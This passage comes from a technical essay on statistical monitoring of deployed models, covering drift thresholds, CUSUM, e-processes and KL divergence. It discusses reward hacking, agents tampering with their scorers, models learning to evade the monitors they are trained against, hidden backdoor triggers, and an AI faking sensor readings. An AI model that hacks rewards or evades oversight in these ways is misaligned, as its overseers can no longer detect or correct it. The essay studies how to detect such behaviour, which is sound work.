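The bigger weakness is that the baseline moves. Suppose that the KL divergence rises by the same amount, a, at every step. The average of the previous 100 values is 50.5a below the current value. The standard deviation of those 100 evenly spaced values is

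a × √((100² − 1)/12) = 28.9a.

The score is therefore 50.5a/28.9a, or about 1.75 sigma. The slope cancels out, so a perfectly steady rise never reaches 3 sigma, however fast the model moves away from the reference. A longer window lowers the score slightly, toward √3, or about 1.73.

Real measurements are noisy, and noise sometimes pushes a value over the threshold. If the noise is normally distributed, the chance of a warning during a steady rise is never more than about 0.7% per step. A fairly steep drift makes warnings rarer than no drift does. Once the divergence rises by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation per step, the chance is about 0.002%, compared with 0.135% for a run with no drift.

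According to the program's documentation, the rolling baseline "will silently follow slow drift". The documented remedy is the setting "frozen", which keeps the baseline fixed once the window has filled. If drift starts after that and raises the measured value by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation per step, the average score reaches 3 sigma in 30 steps. The rolling baseline is still the default for KL divergence, for compatibility with older versions.

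Freezing the baseline can cause false alarms. rlwatch's *Gradient norm spike* describes a detector for sudden growth in the size of training updates. It uses a frozen baseline by default because the size creeps up even in healthy runs, and a rolling average would hide the increase. But with a fixed baseline, that increase will eventually trigger warnings in healthy runs. The same tradeoff applies to deployed models. An engineer who updates the baseline every week may gradually accept a model that has become ruder, but without updates they will get alarms about every new product the shop sells.

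rlwatch's *Reward mean drift* covers a separate rule for slow changes. It gives a warning if the average reward moves in one direction for 50 consecutive steps and by more than 0.1 in total. A single step the other way resets the count. If each step had an independent 90% chance of going up, only 0.5% of 50-step stretches would qualify, so the rule is suited to very smooth drift. Its documentation also concedes that it cannot distinguish reward hacking from a model that is simply getting better at its task.

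### Where the PSI cut-offs come from

A change can be statistically certain and still be small. In the example where refusals rise from 5% to 8%, if the 5% is exact, sigma for the share of refusals in n independent replies is √(0.05 × 0.95/n). With 10,000 replies the rise is 13.8 sigma, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But the PSI for the whole shift is only 0.020, far below the cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.25 customary in credit analysis.

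*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces both cut-offs to a 1994 text by Lewis, who suggested in an example doing nothing below 0.10, investigating between 0.10 and 0.25, and considering a new model above 0.25. Potgieter and colleagues found no statistical argument behind the numbers. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (Du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) also concludes that they have no inherent statistical meaning. Cut-offs also vary between sources. The statistics program Minitab's help page, *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, puts severe drift at 0.2.

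A fixed PSI cut-off does not adjust for sample size. If nothing has changed and the baseline is exact, n times the PSI, where n is the sample size, approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of categories. For three categories, the probability that n × PSI exceeds x is then e^(−x/2). At x = 11.8 this equals 0.27%, the false alarm rate of the 3-sigma rule, so the equivalent PSI threshold is 11.8/n.

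| Replies in the window | Rise in refusals | PSI of the shift | PSI threshold for a 0.27% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 sigma | 0.020 | 0.118 |
| 500 | 3.1 sigma | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 13.8 sigma | 0.020 | 0.0012 |

Simulations show that a fixed cut-off can work badly for both small and large samples. Potgieter and colleagues drew 50 observations from ten equally common categories that had not changed, and the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of their trials. Du Pisanie and Visagie ran a million trials at each of four sample sizes from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and the PSI never reached even 0.1 by chance. A bank with that much data gets no false alarms from these cut-offs but misses many real changes.

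The PSI also depends on how the analyst chooses the categories. In du Pisanie and Visagie's example, ten categories each start with 10% of customers and later alternate between 5% and 15%. The PSI is 0.275, high enough to reject the model. If the analyst merges neighbouring categories in pairs, each pair holds 20% both before and after the shift, and the PSI is zero.

Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, propose reporting the PSI with a 95% confidence band. In their loan data, the index jumped in April 2020, when lockdowns cut weekly applications to as few as 82, but the band was very wide. From May the index stayed moderately high and the band was narrower. They rightly treat these later values as better evidence of change than the April jump.

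Their practical test, which checks whether the band lies entirely above zero, is much less reliable. The PSI cannot be negative, so chance always pushes it upwards. When nothing has changed, their formula gives a standard error of about √(PSI/n) if the baseline is large. The band then lies entirely above zero whenever n × PSI exceeds 1.96², or 3.84. But with ten categories n × PSI averages 9 by chance, and it exceeds 3.84 about 92% of the time. A team that followed this test would investigate almost every week. The chi-square threshold avoids this problem.

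Engineers can account for both the size of a change and its statistical certainty by deciding in advance how much change they will tolerate. Potgieter and colleagues allow each category's share to move by a set amount and calculate the threshold from the worst case within that allowance. Suppose the shop can tolerate refusals of up to 7%. An observed rate of 8% is 3.9 sigma above that level with 10,000 replies but only 0.9 sigma above it with 500, so only the larger sample justifies an alarm.

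### Bonferroni and CUSUM

The simplest way to limit false alarms across many checks is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false alarm probability by the number of checks. It works even when the checks are dependent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If a 5% chance of any false alarm is acceptable in a day of 2,400 checks, each check gets 0.05/2,400, or about 0.002%. For a normal statistic, the threshold is then 4.26 sigma. The engineer can expect false alarms on at most about 18 days a year, instead of several every day, but the node will detect small changes very slowly.

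For small, lasting changes, engineers can add up the evidence from successive checks. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + z − k).

Here z is how many sigmas the latest measurement is above the baseline average, and k is an allowance that stops the total growing when nothing has changed. The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h. A second total watches for falls. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a lasting rise of 1 sigma adds an average of 0.5 per check and should raise an alarm after about ten checks. In the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to catch. This gives the shortest delay in detecting that shift among all charts with the same average wait for a false alarm.

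The table gives the average number of checks before an alarm for one normally distributed metric with a known baseline. The CUSUM figures for shifts up to 1 sigma come from a comparison on the user forum of JMP, a statistics program, and those for larger shifts from NIST.

| Lasting shift | 3-sigma rule | Bonferroni (4.26 sigma) | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 48,000 | 465 |
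| 0.5 sigma | 155 | 11,400 | 38 |
| 1 sigma | 44 | 1,770 | 10.4 |
| 2 sigma | 6.3 | 83 | 4.0 |
| 3 sigma | 2.0 | 9.6 | 2.6 |

With hourly checks, a shift of 1 sigma takes an average of 44 hours to detect with the 3-sigma rule, 74 days with the Bonferroni threshold and about 10 hours with CUSUM. CUSUM is slower only for large shifts. In a NIST example of such a shift, the average of 20 samples suddenly rises at sample 13. CUSUM signals at sample 14, but a 3-sigma chart would have caught the shift at sample 13, which is 5.2 sigma above the average.

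CUSUM also adds up errors in the baseline. If the engineers estimate the average from 16 windows, it will typically be off by about a quarter of a sigma. When the estimate is too low by that much, the monitor behaves as if outputs had shifted and raises a false alarm about every 140 checks instead of every 465. Even with an accurate baseline, 100 metrics checked hourly would produce about five false alarms a day at these settings, so the engineers would have to raise h and accept slower detection.

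Another way to make a control chart more sensitive is to add the Western Electric rules, which also raise an alarm if, for example, two of three consecutive points are more than 2 sigma above the average, or eight in a row fall on the same side of it. According to NIST, the added rules shorten the average wait for a false alarm from 371 checks to about 92.

### Guarantees that last as long as the monitoring

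Any of these methods, run at fixed settings for long enough, will eventually raise a false alarm. An e-process limits the chance of ever raising one.

It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. It must choose its bets so that, if nothing has changed, each one leaves the stake no larger on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever becoming rich:

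P(the stake ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

For a lifetime false alarm probability of at most 1%, the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100.

The shop's node can bet that the share of nasty replies has doubled from 1% to 2%. Each nasty reply multiplies the stake by 0.02/0.01 = 2, and each ordinary one multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.990. If the true share is still 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, as the method requires. A window of 500 replies with 5 nasty ones cuts the stake to about a fifth. A window with 14 nasty ones multiplies it by about 118, which is enough for an alarm if the stake was still 1 before that window.

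But a change usually begins some time after launch. After a quiet day the stake has practically vanished, and winning it back would take far too long. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) therefore divides the initial stake among bets that start at every possible time, with a share of 1/(t(t + 1)) for the bet that starts at check t. The shares add up to 1, so the guarantee still holds, but a later bet has to grow more to make up for its smaller share. In the shop, detecting a doubling would take about 2.7 hours on average if it began at launch and about 9.4 if it began after 1,000 quiet hours. The simple threshold of 12 needs only 3.3 hours whenever the doubling happens, but it gives 46 false alarms a year, whereas the e-process has at most a 1% chance of ever giving one.

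That comparison assumes that the 1% baseline is exact and the replies are independent. Farran's full method needs no baseline. It ranks each new value among all earlier ones, because every rank is equally likely if nothing has changed. The values must still be independent, and a long stable history slows detection. Farran tested the method on simulated numerical predictions with known correct answers. It took an average of 77 observations to detect a sudden change. ADWIN, a detector with an adjustable window and no such lifetime guarantee, took 27 and gave fewer false alarms. When the change at first affected only part of the data, Farran's method took an average of 1,919 observations and ADWIN took 115. The guarantee is most valuable where a false alarm has serious consequences, such as automatically shutting down a service.

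The monitor that Zhang and colleagues designed also limits the chance of a false alarm over its whole lifetime. It raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the average loss since launch exceeds an upper bound on the baseline loss by more than a chosen tolerance. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

Such limits can be wide. For an earlier version of the method, Zhang and colleagues give one formula that adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the baseline loss, where δ is the permitted chance of error and n is the number of labelled examples. With 2,000 examples and a δ of 2.5%, the margin is 3 percentage points. A shop with a baseline loss of 1% could not detect a rise to 2% however long it waited, and would need about 74,000 examples to cut the margin to half a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues use a tighter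 formula in their own method.

Averaging the loss since launch also delays detection. Suppose the loss is 1% for 1,000 hours and then jumps to 5%, and the monitor allows the average to rise by 1 percentage point. After t more hours, the average has risen by 4t/(1,000 + t) points, which exceeds 1 only after 333 hours. Even if the loss were measured without error, the alarm would come about two weeks after the jump. Restarting the average every month would shorten the delay, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

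### Setting a threshold from costs

SAS, a maker of statistics software, lists three ways to design a CUSUM. Engineers can choose the average waits for false and correct alarms, choose the probabilities of error, or minimise the total cost. The argument from cost also works for a single check. Let π be the probability, before the check, that the system has changed. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is after a change than without one. An alarm is worthwhile when

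π × L × (cost of a miss) > (1 − π) × (cost of a false alarm).

If the change would raise a normal statistic by d sigma, L is e^(dz − d²/2) for a result z sigma above the baseline. Solving for z gives the threshold:

z = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(1 − π) × (cost of a false alarm) / (π × (cost of a miss))].

Suppose an unnecessary investigation costs the shop $50, the chance of a harmful change is 1 in 1,000 at each hourly check, and the change would raise the statistic by 3 sigma. A miss costs only the harm done before the next check. If that harm is $500, the best threshold is 3.03 sigma, so the traditional rule happens to be right. If it is $5,000, the best threshold falls to 2.27 sigma, and the shop should accept about 100 false alarms a year, at a cost of about $5,000, to catch the change sooner.

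For a change of 1 sigma and a miss that costs $500, the formula gives a threshold of 5.1 sigma, which the statistic would almost never reach even after the change. One window contains too little evidence about so small a shift, so the shop would do better to add up the evidence from several windows, as CUSUM does. All these thresholds depend on what an hour of harm costs. A shop can estimate that for wrongly refused refunds, but it would struggle to put a dollar figure on a reply that encourages a customer to hurt himself.

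## What outputs can reveal about reward hacking and goals, in theory

Even a well-chosen threshold is useless if the score it applies to doesn't change when the model misbehaves. Reward hacking is a hard case because a hack produces output that the reward program scores as good work. Whether a monitor can detect it depends on what information the monitor receives.

### Four levels of evidence

Suppose a developer asks a coding model for a function that recognises leap years, and rewards the model if the function gives the right answers for 2023, 2024 and 2100. A function that applies the calendar rule earns the reward, but so does a hack that returns "yes" for 2024 and "no" for every other year.

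| Evidence | In the leap-year example | Outputs alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | The share of tasks that pass their tests has risen from 70% to 85% | Yes |
| Text of a single output | The code, which mentions only the year 2024 | Yes |
| Output checked against the true result | The function gives the wrong answer for 2028 | No, the monitor needs a hidden test |
| Output with the model's written reasoning | A note that only the tested years matter | No, the monitor needs the reasoning |

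Summary statistics and the text of single outputs count as outputs alone, because a node can get both from what the model sends its users. A hidden test is one the model never encountered in training, and it requires somebody who knows the right answer. Written reasoning, the working that many models produce before they answer, is also text from the model, but users often don't receive it, and a node outside the developer's company may not either.

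Summary statistics can't distinguish reward hacking from real improvement, because either may raise the number of passed tests. Reading the code would expose the leap-year hack, but other hacks are harder to spot. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a flawed scorer may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, and that a model can guess an answer and then invent a derivation for it. A monitor has to be good enough at mathematics to find the gap in such a derivation.

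A hidden test can catch a wrong function even when its code looks plausible. But an honest mistake would also fail the test, so a failure alone does not prove a hack. Hidden tests can also help train a monitor that never receives their results as input. In *hacktrace* (2026), they help label the monitor's training examples.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools, and its output may be a long transcript. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares monitors that read every message, tool call and tool result with the same monitors when the model's reasoning is removed from the transcript. The comparison isolates what the reasoning contributes.

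### Can behaviour reveal a goal?

Research on inverse reinforcement learning gives a theoretical reason to doubt that monitors can detect goal divergence as well as individual hacks. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function (what it is trying to achieve) from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) showed that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every behaviour optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) found that the ambiguity often remains even with unlimited data.

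Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change what an agent prefers. More observation can remove some of the rest. A taxi driver who always takes the motorway may want speed or a smooth road, and seeing which route he takes when the motorway is jammed would help to show which. But to infer this, we have to assume that the driver is good at getting what he wants.

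*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour, p(R). Any reward function can then fit any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores R and produces that behaviour anyway.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. A chess player who loses every game may be a bad player who wants to win or a brilliant one who wants to lose. In general, if a planner p and a reward function R explain some behaviour, so does −R with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. Adding the two minus signs to a computer program takes only a few extra characters, so the opposite explanation is about as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations, such as a reward of zero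 with a planner that ignores it, are probably simpler than the sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about AI systems that infer human preferences, but their argument applies to any agent whose competence is unknown. Its weakest point is that it measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program, which depends on the programming language. They can only argue that the result holds for "reasonable" languages. They accept that people judge each other's goals all the time and often agree, but attribute this to shared assumptions that observation alone can't supply. An AI developer has further evidence, including the reward used in training, although the model may have learned to pursue something else.

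The best reply is that a monitor needs to find harmful behaviour, not identify the goal behind it. If the shop's chatbot invents a refund policy, the engineer should fix it whether the cause is a mistake or a goal of pleasing customers. The forum post *Misalignment classifiers* supports both sides of this argument. It notes that one agent may fail a test by accident and another on purpose, so the same transcript can be innocent or deceptive. But it also cites cases from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which agents tampered with the program that scored them instead of improving their solutions. A monitor can flag such tampering without identifying the agent's goal.

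I think this reply succeeds for behaviour that the monitor can observe and recognise as harmful, but it is weaker for predictions. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that many researchers can safely ignore the ambiguity because every reward function that fits their data works equally well for their purpose, but that others had problems when they transferred an inferred reward function to a new environment. A chatbot that is polite because it follows the rules and one that is polite because it expects an audit may produce identical text until the audits stop.

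The reply also fails when the harm doesn't appear in the evidence. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers an AI that can tamper with the sensors people use to check its work. Good readings can then mean either that things went well or that the AI faked them. ARC hopes to tell the two cases apart by the different mechanisms inside the model that produce the good readings, which requires more than outputs.

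### The KL cost of choosing the best answer

Even if engineers set aside the question of a model's goals, a large KL divergence from the baseline is an unreliable warning of reward hacking, as best-of-n sampling shows. This method generates n answers to a prompt, scores them with a proxy reward and sends the user only the highest-scoring one. The model's parameters stay the same, but the answers shift towards those with high proxy rewards.

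To calculate the KL divergence, give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the model's possible answers that score lower. For an ordinary answer, every value of u is equally likely. The best of n answers has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the selected answers. Since the average of ln u for these answers is −1/n, the result is

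KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100, this is 4.605 − 0.990 = 3.6 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The formula depends only on n, so the divergence is the same whichever proxy picks the answer. Choosing the most accurate of 100 answers, the longest or the last in alphabetical order gives 3.6 nats in each case, as long as no answers repeat or tie.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula gives an upper limit on the KL divergence, although earlier papers had treated it as exact. If a model gives only two possible answers, each half the time, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is very accurate for long replies. For example, if no single reply has a probability above one in a billion, the error at n = 100 is at most 0.00002 nats.

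A node that sorts replies into categories would measure a smaller divergence but have the same problem. The shop's chatbot complies with 80% of requests. If the proxy prefers any compliant reply to a refusal or a hedge, practically all of the selected replies will comply. The divergence of the category shares will then be ln(1/0.80), or 0.22 nats, whether the proxy picks the most correct of the compliant replies or the most flattering.

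### When more optimisation makes the answers worse

A KL alarm would still be useful if quality always began to fall at a known divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured where the fall begins. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to match its choices, and then optimised a language model against these imperfect proxies.

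The true reward, meaning the score from the large model, rose at first and then fell as the KL divergence grew. This is over-optimisation. Early on, a proxy may correctly favour longer answers because they contain more information, but the language model eventually writes answers so long that they become worse, while the proxy still rewards the length. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward closely followed

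R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α mostly describes the early gain and β the damage from the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers.

For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Suppose two systems both have α = 1, but one has a good proxy with β = 0.25 and the other a worse proxy with β = 0.5. At 4 nats, the first system is at its peak and the second is no better than before optimisation, so an engineer who knew only the KL divergence couldn't tell them apart.

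Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar change in reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the two. They add that irrelevant changes can raise the divergence without affecting the reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while barely raising the divergence. Their experiments also don't account for the possibility that people may prefer answers that only appear to be what they want.

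Later work makes a universal threshold look even less likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that performance grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data, whichever is smaller. Beyond some point, extra divergence brings no benefit without more data. A developer who knows the amount of data can use such results to decide when to stop training. An outside node usually has neither that number nor α and β. If it recorded its baseline after the peak, it will also classify the over-optimised model as normal.

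### Rare hacks with huge rewards

Reward hacking can also occur when the KL divergence is small. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied proxy rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. They proved that a model can then reach any average proxy reward, however high, with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero and no real improvement in its answers.

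For example, suppose that the proxy reward of ordinary answers averages 2, and that the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². A model that gives answers with rewards above 1,000 in 1% of cases, and otherwise behaves normally, has an average reward of about 22 and a KL divergence of about 0.08. If it instead gives answers with rewards above 1,000,000 in one case out of 100,000, the average is again about 22, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. A node that samples 500 replies an hour would then find one of these hacks about every eight days on average.

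The result depends on the tails of the error distribution. If the errors are light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in proxy reward. If they are also independent of true quality, optimising the proxy can produce real improvement. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high rewards. If a chatbot used the highest-scoring string in 1% of its replies, the KL divergence would be 13.35 nats, but the average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The two models were fairly small, though, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

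The theorem also doesn't apply to a bounded reward, such as 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing. Whatever the reward, a tiny KL divergence rules out frequent new hacks, because by Pinsker's inequality the frequency of any behaviour can change by at most √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.0002, for example, allows a change of at most 1 percentage point. But the bound covers every behaviour only if the divergence is calculated over complete outputs. A node that measures only the rates of refusal, hedging and compliance could record zero divergence even if the content of every compliant reply changed.

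### Actions and their consequences

An update to an agent can cause a small divergence at each step but a large one over a whole job. Suppose a coding agent wrongly deletes a file at 0.1% of its steps, and an update raises this to 1%. The KL divergence per step is only 0.014, close to the 0.0105 for the chatbot's modest shift from compliance to refusals and hedges. But if the steps are independent, the chance of at least one wrong deletion in a 200-step job rises from 18% to 87%. The KL divergence is then 1.1 when jobs are compared by whether a file was wrongly deleted.

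*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases a method for preventing reward hacking on this. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, meaning an accepted way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below its level under the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times until self-driving cars learn to block the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway then moves quickly, but the cars stuck behind them can't join it.

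This definition is stricter than the everyday one, since a model that cheats on some tasks but does better overall would not count as reward hacking. It also requires knowing the true reward, so a monitor couldn't apply it using outputs alone.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained systems with two kinds of penalty, one for unusual actions and the other for unusual states or combinations of states and actions. In a simulation of diabetes patients, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A system could give slightly less insulin each time, keeping its actions close to the base policy's, and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

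| Training in the glucose simulation | True reward (thousands, higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward without a penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

The chi-squared divergence penalises very unusual cases more heavily than KL does, but comparing states and actions instead of actions alone made a much bigger difference than the choice of divergence. These results are about training, but the lesson also applies to monitoring. A node that watches an agent should record what happened to the files, the bank balance or the patient, as well as what the agent wrote. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, Laidlaw and colleagues show that comparing actions alone is equivalent to comparing states and actions.

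### How many outputs a monitor needs

A monitor can't flag an output it never receives. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of outputs, independently each time, the chance that n outputs contain no example is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of receiving at least one example, a monitor therefore needs n = ln 0.05/ln(1 − p) outputs, or approximately 3/p. The table assumes a node that reads 500 outputs an hour.

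| Rate of the behaviour | Outputs for a 95% chance of at least one | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | About 680 years |

Drug researchers use the same arithmetic in reverse. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes their "rule of 3": if a side effect appears in none of n patients, its rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). So if a model gives 500 replies in an hour and all are harmless, its rate of harmful replies could still be as high as 0.6%.

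These numbers are optimistic because they assume that the monitor detects every case. A monitor that misses half of them needs twice as many outputs. False positives add to the work, since a 1% rate would produce about 3,000 in 300,000 outputs.

For systems that could cause severe harm, safety engineers typically require a failure probability of around one in a billion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies this standard and argues that no known method of testing only inputs and outputs can show that a system meets it.

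Developers can extrapolate from test results to forecast behaviour too rare to appear in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad response. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Developers can also actively search for rare behaviour. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods that train a model to produce realistic examples of a chosen behaviour, such as profanity. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which collects real examples by repeated sampling and trains the model on them.

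No amount of sampling can reveal a behaviour that occurs only in situations the sample leaves out. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models whose behaviour depends on a trigger that is rare in tests but common in use. If a tester sends 10,000 prompts and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing the trigger, the tester has a 61% chance of never encountering it. The paper also shows, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that a model could contain a trigger that no tester with realistic computing power could find.

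This is a good reason to monitor live outputs as well as fixed test prompts. If customers supply the trigger in 10% of conversations, a random sample of live traffic will soon include it, provided the node samples from those customers.

### Correcting only what the monitor flags

Acting on a monitor's alarms can make the monitor less informative. Suppose a model hacks 100 of every 10,000 tasks and the monitor catches 80. If developers train the model until it stops producing the hacks that the monitor flags, the alarms fall from 80 to zero, but the hacks fall only from 100 to 20. The monitor catches none of the remaining 20, so the monitor's record looks the same as it would for an honest model.

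Training can also teach a model hacks that the monitor misses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models still learned to hack when training penalised whatever a monitor flagged, and that some learned to evade the monitor.

One objection is that developers can use the monitor only to decide whether to release a model, and start again if it fails, instead of training against it. The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses an analogy to explain how this differs from training. If Bob asks passers-by to translate a French phrase, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But if he offers £1,000,000, people who don't speak French will look up the translation, so success no longer shows who speaks it.

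Basic probability supports this. If developers train five models and release the one with the fewest alarms, the chance of releasing a model that secretly evades the monitor is at most five times the chance that a single training run produces one. There is no comparable limit on that chance when thousands of training steps reward evasion. But selection doesn't help much when few candidates are aligned. If only 1% of models are aligned, and they are twice as likely as the others to pass the check, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

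Another objection is that developers can train against some monitors and keep others for measurement. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about Bob, argues that some measures of alignment are more useful in training and others are more useful held in reserve. Dividing monitors this way works only if the reserved ones catch hacks that the training ones miss. If both rely on the same language model, they may well miss the same hacks.

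*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* suggests that the pattern of a monitor's errors can matter more than their number. Simulated monitors with lower accuracy but uncorrelated errors worked better in training than the real ones, probably because the model could not learn a reliable way around them. Developers could test whether a reserved monitor is independent enough by training a model against another monitor, using hidden tests to find the remaining hacks, and counting how many the reserved monitor catches.

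## Experiments on drift detectors and their false alarms

Theoretical false alarm rates depend on assumptions, such as independent outputs, that may not hold in practice. Researchers can check the rates by building a stream of data in which nothing changes and counting the alarms. They can then add a change at a known time and measure how long each detector takes to raise an alarm.

### Thirty days without drift

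Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested five detectors on the Adult Income dataset, a table of census records with about 30,000 usable rows and 14 columns, such as age and occupation. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring with one check a day. Each day's window was a random sample from the same data as the baseline, so every alarm was false. Singh tried windows of 50 to 500 rows and ran each setting with five random seeds to vary the samples.

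The PSI detector used ten bins, each holding a tenth of the baseline, and raised an alarm above 0.2. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For age, it compares the share of people below each age in the baseline and in the window, and takes the largest difference. MMD compares whole rows by their similarity, and least-squares density difference (LSDD) estimates how far apart two probability densities are. In their standard form, KS, MMD and LSDD raised an alarm if chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time. Adversarial validation, which trains a small model to distinguish baseline rows from new ones, raised an alarm if the model's AUROC reached 0.6.

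The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm, out of 30.

| Rows per day | PSI | KS | LSDD | MMD | Adversarial validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

With 50 rows a day, PSI raised a false alarm every day. Even with 200 rows, its rate would mean about 19 false alarms a year. The small differences between KS, LSDD and MMD mean little, because a difference of 0.2 days is one alarm in the 150 days covered by the five seeds.

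### Why PSI is too high in small windows

Even without drift, chance keeps PSI above zero, and the chi-square approximation shows by how much. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk*, cite a version by Yurdakul and Naranjo that also allows for chance in the baseline. The average PSI is then

(bins − 1) × (1/window size + 1/baseline size).

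With 10 bins, 50 rows in the window and 30,000 in the baseline, this is 9 × (1/50 + 1/30,000), or 0.18, so the threshold of 0.2 is barely above the average for an ordinary day. With 100 rows in the window the average falls to 0.09, and with 200 rows to 0.045.

According to the same approximation, a single column exceeds 0.2 by chance on 35% of days with 50 rows. Singh does not explain how the detector combined the columns. If an alarm in any of 14 independent columns counted, there would be a false alarm on 99.8% of days, which agrees with the experiment. But under the same assumption, the approximation predicts false alarms on only about 7 days in 30 with 100 rows, where Singh counted 29.0, and on 0.2 days in 30 with 150 rows, where Singh counted 12.2.

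Rare values may explain the difference. Columns such as occupation have values that few people share, so bins of equal size are often impossible. A bin that should hold 2% of the rows is empty in 13% of samples of 100. PSI is undefined for an empty bin, so software often replaces the zero with a small number. If that number is 0.0001, that bin alone adds 0.105 to the PSI, more than half the threshold.

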